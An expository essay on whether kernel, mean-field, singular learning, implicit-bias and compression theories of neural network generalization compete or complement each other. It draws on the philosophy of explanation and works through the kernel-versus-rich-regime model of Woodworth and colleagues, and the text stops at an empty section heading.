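# Whether theories of neural network learning are rivals or complementary descriptions

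## Five kinds of theory and what each describes

Deep learning theory is the attempt to explain mathematically why trained neural networks work, and especially why they do well on data they were not trained on. It has no single accepted framework. Researchers have developed several theories, which use different mathematics and often come from different communities. Five come up often: kernel theory, mean-field theory, singular learning theory, the study of implicit bias, and accounts based on compression. All five draw on the same few basic concepts.

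### Networks, training and the parameter-function map

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$. The input $x$ might be the pixel values of a photograph, and the output might be a score for each of ten kinds of object. The weights $\theta$ are the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. A small image classifier has about a million weights, and a large language model has hundreds of billions.

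Training means adjusting $\theta$. A loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ measures how badly the network's outputs match the correct answers, or labels, in a training set. Gradient descent starts from random weights and lowers the loss in small steps,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t),$$

where the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction of steepest increase and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is expensive, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch of examples at each step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing in this process is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient. The trouble is that there are so many of them, and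 they interact.

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share of new examples from the same source that it gets wrong, and a network generalizes when its test error is low. Modern networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than training examples. They can then represent many functions that fit the training data perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. A learning system's inductive bias is whatever makes it learn some of these functions rather than others.

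The parameter-function map takes a network's weights to the function they compute. Many settings of the weights can give the same function. In a toy network with two weights, $f(x;a,b) = abx$, the settings $(2,3)$, $(1,6)$ and $(-2,-3)$ all compute $6x$, as does every other point on the curve $ab = 6$. Real networks have the same redundancy on a much larger scale. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights $\theta$ but not the function.

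Some of the theories are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over weights, and updates it on the data $D$ to get the posterior, $p(\theta\mid D) \propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$. The parameter-function map turns the prior over weights into a prior over functions, so a function that many weight settings compute can start with a large share of the probability. Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights and no posterior, so a Bayesian result applies to a network trained by SGD only with a further argument.

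### The random-label experiment

The classical explanation of generalization is based on capacity, which measures how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary data. The class of straight lines that divide a plane in two has low capacity, while the class of polynomial curves of every degree has infinite capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) lay out the theorem behind this explanation in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If a class has finite capacity and the training set is large enough, then with high probability training error and test error are close for every function in the class at once, whatever distribution the examples come from. Low training error is therefore good evidence of low test error when the class is simple enough.

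Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this could be why image classifiers generalize. They took CIFAR10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. The labels then had no connection to the pictures, so no learner could beat the 10% accuracy of guessing on new images. They trained several common architectures on these labels with the same settings as before. Training did not stall or slow down badly, as they had expected it would.

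| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

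These figures come from runs without explicit regularization, meaning penalties and other techniques used to discourage overfitting. All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. They took longer to fit the random labels than the true ones, by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5 according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 LessWrong post. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The CIFAR10 networks also fitted images of pure Gaussian noise.

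With the same class of functions and the same algorithm, the small Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 points on the true labels and about 90 points on the random ones. A capacity bound holds for every data distribution, so it has to allow for the 90-point gap. It also doesn't depend on the labels, so its value is the same for the true ones, and a bound that large can't explain why their gap was only 14 points. The problem is almost explicit in one standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, which is defined as how well a class of functions can fit random labels.

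The capacity account still fails if we count only the functions that SGD can reach in practice, because SGD reached the memorizing solutions without any special help. Adding explicit regularization to the account doesn't fix it either. When Zhang and colleagues turned regularization off, the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, the classical theorems still hold after this experiment, but their premises fail for these networks. A commenter beneath *The paper that killed deep learning theory* objected that a standard 2014 textbook already covered bounds that treat some functions in a class as simpler than others, and that these bounds avoid the problem. That objection seems right, so the lesson is narrower. An explanation has to refer to something that differs between the run on true labels and the run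 on random ones. All five families of theory do this, but they locate the difference in different places.

### The five families

Kernel theory describes how the network's function changes over the course of training. It assumes that the weights barely move from their starting values $\theta_0$, so that the approximation $f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$ holds throughout. The network then behaves like a linear model on fixed features, and its training depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), $K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$, a measure of similarity between inputs. With a squared loss and very small steps, the output at any input $x$ obeys

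$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\bigl(f_t(x_i)-y_i\bigr),$$

so each training example $x_i$ pulls on the prediction at $x$ in proportion to its own remaining error and its similarity to $x$. Jacot and colleagues introduced the NTK in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018); they proved, in the summary that *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) gives, that the kernel converges to a fixed limit as the layers become infinitely wide. What comes out is an explicit formula for the trained function, and from that a prediction of its test error. The labels enter through quantities such as $y^\top K^{-1}y$, which is small when the labels follow the kernel's dominant patterns and large when they are noise. The price is that the features never change, which is why Suh and Cheng (2024), in *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning*, conclude that networks in this regime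 cannot account for feature learning.

Mean-field theory also takes the width to infinity, but shrinks the network's output faster as the width grows, which forces the weights to move farther during training. It describes the neurons as a population, without tracking each one. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron has incoming weights $w$ and an outgoing weight $a$, and the output is an average over neurons, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. As $N$ grows, the average becomes an integral over a probability distribution $\rho_t(a,w)$, and the theory gives an equation for how that distribution changes during training. Features change too. Simon and colleagues cite several results where the answer depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, and the distribution of first-layer weights shifts to amplify those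 directions. Suh and Cheng list as weaknesses the need for infinite width and the difficulty of extending the analysis to deep networks. Later work has extended the scaling itself to networks of any depth.

Singular learning theory (SLT), which Watanabe developed, describes the posterior over weights. Textbook Bayesian statistics assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around the best weights, so that the volume of weights with excess loss below $\epsilon$ shrinks like $\epsilon^{d/2}$ for a model with $d$ weights. Neural networks violate this assumption because many weight settings compute the same function. For example, if the correct function for the toy network $abx$ is zero, the perfect weights form a cross, $a=0$ or $b=0$, and the loss is not bowl-shaped near its centre. SLT replaces $d/2$ with a learning coefficient $\lambda$, so that the volume shrinks like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ up to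 logarithmic factors. For the toy network, $\lambda$ is $1/2$, while $d/2$ is 1. SLT assumes a Bayesian learner with a large amount of data, and gives asymptotic formulas in terms of $\lambda$ for the learner's test error and for the marginal likelihood (the probability the model gives the data after averaging over its prior). The value of $\lambda$ depends on the function that best fits the data, and therefore on the labels. Many who use SLT also want to explain ordinary training as a sequence of phase transitions shaped by the geometry of the loss, but the Bayesian theorems don't cover this.

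The study of implicit bias asks which of the many perfect fits to the training data the training algorithm selects. Implicit bias is the part of the inductive bias that comes from the algorithm and not from the loss. Zhang and colleagues work through the simplest case, a linear model $w^\top x$ with more weights than examples, so $Xw=y$ has infinitely many solutions. If SGD starts at $w=0$, every step adds a multiple of some training input, so $w$ always has the form $X^\top\alpha$. Substituting this gives $XX^\top\alpha=y$, which has one solution when the training inputs are linearly independent. The resulting $w$ is the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. This research typically produces theorems of this kind, each for a stated algorithm, starting point and architecture, usually a simplified one. Knowing which solution is selected is not enough to explain why it generalizes. A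 kernel version of the calculation got 1.2% test error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the error, even though the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

Compression accounts describe code length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training images, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. The sender can transmit a network that predicts the labels, plus a list of its mistakes, and the total number of bits is a description length for the labels. If a network has a $k$-bit code, in a coding scheme that the analyst chose before seeing the data, a standard bound limits the gap between test and training error on $m$ examples to roughly $\sqrt{k\ln 2/(2m)}$. The bound is useless for random labels, as it should be. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes carry about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces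 them all can hardly have a shorter code, so the bound exceeds 1. A network that fits the true labels can have a shorter code. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that recent bounds of this type for real networks are informative, but observe that they are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. This compressibility is an assumption about the data that the bound does not establish.

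| Theory | Object described | Main assumption | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel theory | The network's function during training | Weights stay near their starting values | Formula for the trained function and its expected test error |
| Mean-field theory | The distribution of neurons | Infinite width, with a scaling that makes weights move | Equation of motion for the distribution |
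| Singular learning theory | The posterior over weights | A Bayesian learner with a large amount of data | Asymptotic formulas for test error and marginal likelihood |
| Implicit bias | The solution that training selects | A specific algorithm, starting point and architecture | Theorem that identifies the solution |
| Compression | The code length of model and data | A code, chosen in advance, in which good solutions are short | Upper bound on test error |

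### Complements or replacements

Researchers disagree about how these accounts relate. Simon and colleagues want a unified "learning mechanics" modeled on physics. They survey several perspectives, including SLT and the information-theoretic one, and call them "essentially all complementary". Ringel (2025), in *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, proposes stating the separate problems in the mathematics physicists use for systems with very many interacting parts. *Mean field sequence*, an online introduction to mean-field theory, takes the looser view that progress means collecting an encyclopedia of idealized models and using whichever one helps.

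In a LessWrong post, Hoogland dismissed most of the results called deep learning theory. The poster of *The paper that killed deep learning theory* wrote in the discussion below it that they expected nothing more from the classical approach, and credited SLT with insights that the older theory lacked. A commenter replied that those insights were standard and predated SLT. Within days, the same poster published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, having found the work on infinite-width networks more interesting on a second reading.

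Both attitudes can appear in one paper. Simon and colleagues value the kernel limit as a case they can solve exactly, but they also take its frozen features as a sign that it is "not the right one to study". The table does not settle whether the theories conflict. A distribution of neurons and a posterior over weights are different objects, but theories of them can each imply a test error for the same network, and those errors may differ.

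## What makes two theories rivals

People who disagree about whether two theories of deep learning conflict often mean different things by "conflict". A workable definition is that two theories are rivals when they include claims about the same system, on the same question, that cannot all be true.

Two theories are rivals if they make incompatible claims about the same question and the same system. The system includes the network, the data, the training algorithm, the starting weights and the length of training, so a formula for networks that start from large weights and a formula for networks that start from small ones can give different answers without contradicting each other. A forecast of how long training takes doesn't compete, at least on its face, with a forecast of test error, because they answer different questions. Two theories can also use different mathematics without making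 incompatible claims.

### Theorems and claims of application

Jacot and colleagues proved that the neural tangent kernel (NTK) converges to a fixed limit as network width goes to infinity. No experiment on a finite network can refute that theorem, and neither can a correct theorem about Bayesian posteriors. To explain a real image classifier with a theorem, a theorist must also claim that the classifier meets the theorem's conditions closely enough for the conclusion to hold approximately. This claim of application is empirical and may be false. Since correct theorems can't contradict each other, rivalry in deep learning theory is nearly always between claims of application.

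In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan asked Murfet, a University of Melbourne mathematician who works on SLT, how SLT compares with kernel theory. Murfet said he was no expert on kernel theory, but he thought the infinite-width limit was well justified at the start of training, when the weights are independent. He also credited it with practical success in choosing learning rates. Later in training, he said, its "claims to applicability" become hypotheses. He held SLT to the same standard, saying nobody has rigorously justified the step from its Bayesian theorems to SGD.

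As part of their program, Simon and colleagues want a theory of learning to be explicit about the regime in which it holds, and they want teachers to present those limits along with the theory, as physicists do.

### Four verdicts

For any pair of claims from two theories, there are four possible verdicts.

| Verdict | What it means | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The same result in other words | Each claim follows from the other | A derivation in both directions |
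| Different questions | Both claims can be true of one network, and neither settles the other | Writing out both questions in full |
| Different regimes | The claims hold under conditions that no single network meets | A variable, such as width, that takes a network from one regime to the other |
| Real competition | The claims answer the same question about the same network and cannot all be true | A measurement on which they differ |

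Two theories can be rivals in some of their claims and not in others. Kernel theory and mean-field theory describe different regimes when each is applied only in its own limit. But if one researcher claims that a particular image classifier behaves like the kernel limit and another claims it behaves like the mean-field limit, those two claims conflict.

Some philosophers of science would call this definition of rivalry too strict. Schupbach and Glass (2017), in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, argue that hypotheses can compete even when both might be true. One of their examples is the extinction of the dinosaurs. An impact from space and massive volcanism are compatible, and before anyone looks at the evidence, neither makes the other much less likely. But either could account for the extinction, so accepting one weakens the support that the extinction gives to the other.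 On their account, hypotheses $H$ and $H'$ compete in light of evidence $E$ when

$$\Pr(H \mid H' \,\&\, E) < \Pr(H \mid E).$$

In one of their scenarios, each hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.1, independently of the other. The evidence has probability 0.8 if both are true, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.08 if neither is. The evidence raises the probability of $H$ from 0.1 to about 0.33, and learning that $H'$ is true then lowers it to about 0.15. If the probability of the evidence when only one hypothesis is true were below about 0.25 instead of 0.5, the effect would reverse and the hypotheses would support each other.

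Theories of deep learning can compete in this way too. Suppose a kernel calculation accurately predicts a network's low test error. The network may also have a short description, but the low error is then weaker evidence that this description explains anything. This relation is weaker than rivalry, because a measurement that confirms one of two rivals refutes the other, whereas proof of an impact does not rule out the volcanism hypothesis.

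Rewording the hypotheses as "the primary cause was an impact" and "the primary cause was volcanism" would turn the weaker relation into the stronger one. Schupbach and Glass object that this replaces the hypotheses scientists actually hold with different ones. Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, raises a related puzzle about how a hypothesis with one cause can compete with one that combines several causes, even though the combined hypothesis seems to entail the simpler one. "Implicit bias explains generalization" and "implicit bias and compressible data together explain generalization" are an example. They exclude each other only if the first means that implicit bias is enough by itself, and researchers in this field often don't say whether they mean that.

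### The argument for complementarity

Simon and colleagues' view that the main perspectives are complementary is a common one. The simplest argument for it goes like this:

1. Each theory is an answer to a different question.
2. Answers to different questions cannot conflict.
3. So the theories do not conflict.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and this kind of reasoning works well in some fields. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions that biologists ask about a behavior: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual animal, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. A robin sings in spring because longer days change its hormone levels, and also because song keeps other robins out of its territory. These explanations answer different questions, so they are not competing theories of birdsong. Marr's levels of analysis, from the study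 of vision, divide up questions similarly.

Nearly all of the five families of deep learning theory try to explain why networks generalize, or do well on new data, so the families don't divide up so neatly. As Filan described the kernel account to Murfet, networks generalize because the kernel makes them learn certain features, plausibly simpler ones, before others. In SLT, a Bayesian learner's error after $n$ examples exceeds the lowest achievable error by about $\lambda/n$ for large $n$, so a smaller learning coefficient $\lambda$ means better generalization. People who study implicit bias explain generalization by the solution that the algorithm selects, and people who work on compression explain it by the short code.

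A defender of the argument can reply that this is several questions with the same wording. Philosophers have a way to check this. Bas van Fraassen, Alan Garfinkel and Peter Lipton each argued that a request for an explanation usually has a hidden contrast, so that "why P?" is short for "why P rather than Q?" *Explanation's Many Contrasts* uses van Fraassen's example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which could mean why he ate it rather than throwing it away, or why he ate it rather than doing something else altogether. In Garfinkel's example, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that this was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly.

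Lipton added that a good answer has to cite a difference between the two cases. Some philosophers deny that all explanations are contrastive, but the tool is useful even if only some of them are. With Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it separates at least three questions:

- Why did the small Inception network have a small gap between training and test accuracy on the true labels, rather than the large one it had on random labels? Only the labels differed, so by Lipton's condition the answer has to mention them.
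- Why did Inception reach the test accuracy it did on the true labels, rather than the much lower accuracy of the plain networks? Here the data were the same and the architectures differed. Kernel theory has something to offer, because a network's kernel depends on its architecture.
- Why did training end at this perfect fit to the training data, rather than at another perfect fit that does worse on new images? Now the data and the architecture are both the same, and the answer has to be something that favors one setting of the weights over another.

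Writing out the contrasts removes some apparent conflicts. A claim about labels and a claim about architectures can both be correct because they answer different questions. But this doesn't help with the last question. People who study implicit bias say that the algorithm favors some perfect fits. The answer from SLT is that a Bayesian learner prefers regions of weight space with a low learning coefficient, with the further claim that SGD ends up in similar places. These two answers address the same question, but they might still be compatible. Murfet thinks they describe the same process in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers. When their weights start small, such networks tend to fit the data with simple, low-rank functions first and move to more complex ones in stages. He said that extending this account to general networks is a big leap.

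### Can answers to different questions conflict?

Even if every theory did answer a different question, the theories could still conflict, because an answer to one question can assume something that an answer to another denies. "How long did the robin take to learn its song?" and "Which genes fix the song in full?" are different questions, but if the robin had to learn its song, any answer to the second that names genes is false.

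One researcher might calculate a network's test error from the NTK at the start of training, while another studies the order in which the same network learns its features. The calculation assumes that the features stay fixed, but the second researcher assumes that they change. If the features do change, the calculation is unjustified, although its result might still happen to be close.

Answers can also make each other redundant. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended a principle of explanatory exclusion, on which an event cannot have more than one "complete and independent explanation" (quoted in McIntyre 2002, *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion*). His main case was human action, which we explain by a person's beliefs and desires and a physiologist explains by nerves and muscles. If the physiological explanation is complete, there seems to be nothing left for the beliefs and desires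 to explain. Kim allowed that both explanations can be correct if one reduces to the other, but he said that there is then really only one explanation. He thought that if two theories claim to explain the same phenomena and neither reduces to the other, one of them must be rejected.

McIntyre objects that people always explain an event as described in some vocabulary, and one event can have many descriptions. This amounts to saying that the two explanations explain different things, much as a defender of complementarity would reply. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, examined several versions of this reply and found none of the standard ones entirely successful. They also argued that Kim could keep his principle only by giving up his long-standing criticism of nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend on physical ones without reducing to them.

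Kim's principle has limited force here, because few results in deep learning theory are offered as complete explanations. Compression bounds, for instance, take the compressibility of the data as given. But it is still useful to ask whether a pair of theories meets his two conditions. If the theories aren't independent, they may be the same result in different words. Kernel theory and implicit bias overlap in this way. A theorem about implicit bias shows that, in the kernel regime, gradient descent selects the perfect fit nearest to the starting function, with distance measured by a norm that the kernel defines. The kernel account and this implicit-bias account are therefore not separate reasons why a network generalizes.

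### True results "meet somewhere"

Murfet reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He told Filan that mathematics isn't really divided into camps that disagree, so "if things are both true, then they meet somewhere". Some researchers correct the infinite-width limit for finite width by adding higher-order terms, and Murfet suspected that the techniques SLT uses for certain integrals would connect with those corrections. He expected everything to fit together eventually, though he said the two literatures are "quite separated" for now.

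This has to be right for theorems, since a proof in one literature can't refute a proof in another. But it leaves open which theorem's conditions a given network meets, which is what the rivals disagreed about. It also doesn't show where the two theories meet, and that can be hard to find. Filan pointed out that the size of the random starting weights can decide whether a network learns features, and asked how SLT would represent this. People often treat the distribution of starting weights as the Bayesian prior, but in SLT's formulas the prior's influence becomes negligible as the data grow. Murfet said he hadn't thought about it, but speculated that the prior could still matter at the amounts of data used in experiments, since the relevant term was not negligible in one of his group's small models.

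Researchers have found where kernel theory and one important result about implicit bias connect, and the mathematics is simple enough to do by hand.

### A model with four weights

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a linear function whose coefficients are differences of squares. With two inputs it is

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2.$$

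The trainable weights are $u_1, u_2, v_1, v_2$. All four start at the same value $\alpha$, so the function starts at zero. If the only training example is $x=(1,2)$ with label $y=2$, every point on the line $w_1+2w_2=2$ fits it perfectly. Of these points, $(0.4, 0.8)$ has the smallest sum of squares $w_1^2+w_2^2$, and $(0,1)$ has the smallest sum of absolute values $|w_1|+|w_2|$. The second point is sparse, meaning that it gives one of the inputs zero weight.

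The derivatives of $f$ are $2u_ix_i$ and $-2v_ix_i$, so the NTK at the start is

$$K(x,x') = \sum_i (4u_i^2+4v_i^2)\,x_ix'_i = 8\alpha^2\, x\cdot x',$$

which treats the two inputs alike. Now train with a squared loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each $u_i$ grows at a rate proportional to itself, to $x_i$ and to the remaining error, and each $v_i$ shrinks correspondingly. The solution is $u_i=\alpha e^{sx_i}$ and $v_i=\alpha e^{-sx_i}$, where $s$ starts at zero and increases until the example fits. This gives

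$$w_1 = 2\alpha^2\sinh(2s),\qquad w_2=2\alpha^2\sinh(4s),\qquad \frac{w_2}{w_1}=2\cosh(2s).$$

If $\alpha$ is large, a tiny $s$ is enough to fit the example. Then $\cosh(2s)$ is close to 1, $w_2$ is twice $w_1$, and training ends near $(0.4,0.8)$. If $\alpha$ is small, $s$ has to become large, the ratio grows without limit, and training ends near $(0,1)$. Solving for $s$ at four values of $\alpha$ gives these results:

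| Starting value $\alpha$ | Final $(w_1,w_2)$ | Growth of the kernel on input 1 | Growth of the kernel on input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.400, 0.800) | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 4.9 times | 48 times |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 50 times | 4,975 times |

At $\alpha=10$ the kernel hardly changes, and kernel theory describes the training almost exactly. At $\alpha=0.1$ the kernel changes until it weights the second input about ten times as heavily as the first, which is a very simple kind of feature learning.

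Woodworth and colleagues proved a theorem that covers every $\alpha$ in between, for any number of inputs and examples. If gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it is the one that minimizes

$$Q_\alpha(w)=\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac z2\right).$$

For large $\alpha$ this behaves like the sum of squares, and for small $\alpha$ like the sum of absolute values. The claims "gradient flow finds the least-squares-norm solution" and "gradient flow finds the sparse solution" appear to contradict each other because each omits a condition on $\alpha$. With those conditions included, both are limits of one theorem and describe different regimes.

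The same model also produces the other verdicts. A Bayesian with a Gaussian prior centered on zero for $w_1$ and $w_2$ finds that the most probable perfect fit is $(0.4,0.8)$, because maximizing that prior is the same as minimizing the sum of squares. This is also the large-$\alpha$ kernel solution. Another Bayesian might put the Gaussian prior on $u_i$ and $v_i$ instead, which means minimizing $\sum_i(u_i^2+v_i^2)$. For a given coefficient $w_i$, $u_i^2+v_i^2$ is smallest when $u_i$ or $v_i$ is zero, and it then equals $|w_i|$. The minimum sum is therefore 1.2 for $(0.4,0.8)$ and 1 for $(0,1)$, so the most probable setting of the weights computes the sparse function. The two Bayesians use the same kind of prior and disagree only because one places it on the coefficients and the other on the parameters that the parameter-function map turns into coefficients. Neither calculation describes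 the whole posterior, which also covers other perfect fits and whose learning coefficient concerns volumes of weights.

The second Bayesian's penalty and gradient flow from small weights are different results, even though both lead to $(0,1)$. Woodworth and colleagues also analyzed deeper versions of the model, with $w_i=u_i^D-v_i^D$ for $D\ge 3$. In these versions, gradient flow from small weights still minimizes $\sum_i|w_i|$, but the penalty on the weights amounts to minimizing $\sum_i|w_i|^{2/D}$, which can select a different solution on other data.

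Theories can also be real rivals, giving different answers to the same question about the same system. Woodworth and colleagues show that gradient descent finds the perfect fit closest to its starting weights at both extremes of $\alpha$, but not in between. This contradicts the natural guess that it always finds the closest fit. In the training example above with $\alpha=0.1$, the closest perfect fit is about $(0.028, 0.986)$, while gradient flow ends at $(0.097, 0.952)$.

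The model also shows that answers to different questions can conflict. At $\alpha=0.1$, a calculation that keeps the kernel frozen at its starting value gives a time for getting halfway to the label that is about six times too long, because the real kernel grows during training. Someone who used the frozen kernel to calculate how long training takes and the small-$\alpha$ limit to determine which solution it reaches would be answering the two questions with incompatible assumptions.

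Which solution generalizes better depends on the true function. If the true function is $x_2$, the sparse solution is exactly right and the kernel solution predicts 0.4 for the input $(1,0)$, where the correct answer is 0. If the true coefficients are $(0.4,0.8)$, the kernel solution is exactly right. The difference can be large in higher dimensions. Woodworth and colleagues considered problems with $d$ inputs of which only $r$ matter. Generalizing well on these problems requires a number of examples proportional to $r\log d$ when $\alpha$ is small and to $d$ when $\alpha$ is large.

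Anyone who uses one of these limits to explain a real network therefore has to say which $\alpha$ the network resembles, and the two limits then compete. Woodworth and colleagues argued that the small-$\alpha$ limit is more relevant to understanding deep learning's success. But in their own experiments with deep nonlinear networks, the standard starting weights put the networks right on the edge of the kernel regime. They suggested that networks may do best there, because very small starting weights help generalization but make training slow to start.

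A real network also has no single $\alpha$, and its width matters. Woodworth and colleagues studied a wider version of the model in which each input has $k$ pairs of weights. As $k$ grows, the regime depends on $\sigma\sqrt{k}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the function's coefficients at the start of training. If $\sigma\sqrt{k}$ goes to infinity, the model enters the kernel regime, even if $\sigma$ goes to zero. The four-weight model can't show this effect of width. It is also too small for a true mean-field limit, which uses a probability distribution to describe a large population of neurons.

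## The two infinite-width limits as idealizations

Kernel theory and mean-field theory both study networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer, but features stay fixed during training in kernel theory and change in mean-field theory. This difference comes from how much each theory scales down the network's output as the number of neurons grows.

### How the output scale freezes the features

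Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons, and write it as

$$f(x)=\frac{s}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x),$$

where the starting weights are random numbers of ordinary size. Kernel theory uses an overall factor of $1/\sqrt N$, which means $s=\sqrt N$. Mean-field theory uses $1/N$, which means $s=1$.

Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. Gradient descent moves each neuron in a direction that helps, so if every neuron moves by a small amount $\delta$, each contributes about $s\delta/N$ and together they contribute about $s\delta$. Each neuron therefore has to move by about $1/s$. In the mean-field case this is about 1 at every width, so the neurons change substantially. In the kernel case it is $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.01 in a network with 10,000 neurons and vanishes in the limit.

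The output still changes in the kernel case because many tiny changes add up. *Neural Tangent Kernel* explains that each hidden activation varies less as the width grows, but the collective variation is large enough for the lower layers to contribute to learning. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* is therefore misleading when it says that only the last layer's weights change noticeably in this limit. In Jacot and colleagues' experiments, the kernel had grown visibly after 200 training steps in networks of width 500, but had barely changed in networks of width 10,000.

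The two scalings also start from different functions. Before training, the sum over neurons has $N$ terms with random signs, so its typical size is $\sqrt N$ and the typical size of the output is $s/\sqrt N$. As $N$ grows, the output stays at about 1 with kernel scaling and shrinks to zero with mean-field scaling. With kernel scaling, the central limit theorem implies that the outputs on any finite set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, so the random starting function becomes a Gaussian process. Radford Neal noticed this for one hidden layer in 1994, and others later extended it to deep networks.

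Describing the mean-field limit takes more than one fixed kernel. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, treat the neurons as particles in a gas, where a particle's position $\theta$ is the set of weights belonging to one neuron. They proved that the density of particles $\rho_t$ follows

$$\partial_t\rho_t = 2\xi(t)\,\nabla_\theta\cdot\bigl(\rho_t\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\bigr),\qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta').$$

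Here $\xi(t)$ sets the step size. $V$ is low for neurons whose output matches the labels, and $U$ is high for pairs of neurons that produce similar outputs. Each particle moves downhill on $\Psi$, and the shape of $\Psi$ changes as the other particles move. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach worked out the same limit at around the same time, as did Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden.

The approximation is good when $N$ is much larger than the number of weights per neuron, the steps are small, and training never reuses an example. Mei and colleagues tested it on a network of 800 neurons trained to distinguish two clouds of points in 40 dimensions with the same center but different spreads. The distribution of weight lengths during training closely matched the equation's prediction. They stressed that such examples aren't realistic.

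### One family that contains both limits

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, put both scalings into one family, which also covers deep networks. For a network of width $N$, each member of the family multiplies the trainable parameters of layer $l$ by $N^{-a_l}$ to give the layer's weights, initializes those parameters at random with typical size $N^{-b_l}$, and sets the learning rate to $\eta N^{-c}$. From these exponents, Yang and Hu calculate a number $r$ such that training changes the features in the last hidden layer by about $N^{-r}$.

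| Recipe | $r$ | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with learning rate proportional to $1/N$ | 1/2 | Kernel |
| Neural tangent | 1/2 | Kernel |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0 | Feature learning |
| Maximal update (μP), any depth | 0 | Feature learning |

Some recipes are useless because the activations or outputs diverge as the width grows, or because the function never changes. Yang and Hu proved that every remaining recipe falls into exactly one of two classes, a result they call the Dynamical Dichotomy. In the infinite-width limit, the features change if $r=0$, while the function follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel if $r>0$.

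The kernel regime is defined only by the function's equation of motion, so the theorem doesn't rule out feature learning there merely by definition. The two can occur together in other models. For example, a linear network with one hidden layer that trains only its first layer has changing features and a fixed kernel. The proof excludes this case by assuming a nonlinear activation function, either tanh or a smooth version of ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. It also assumes that the number of training steps doesn't grow with the width.

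The theorem rules out some limits that seem natural. For example, adding higher-order terms to the kernel equation gives dynamics that no recipe in the family has as its infinite-width limit. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers, which rescale the gradients during training. For these optimizers, the kernel regime becomes a nonlinear "operator" regime, and the limits still fall into two classes.

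As theorems, the kernel and mean-field results are compatible because they concern different recipes. Yang and Hu prove that the standard recipe, a default in common software, leads to a kernel limit when the learning rate is small enough to keep training stable. They add that this doesn't contradict the feature learning people observe in standard networks of finite width. The two results can conflict only when people claim that they apply to a particular finite network.

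### Which limit do real networks resemble?

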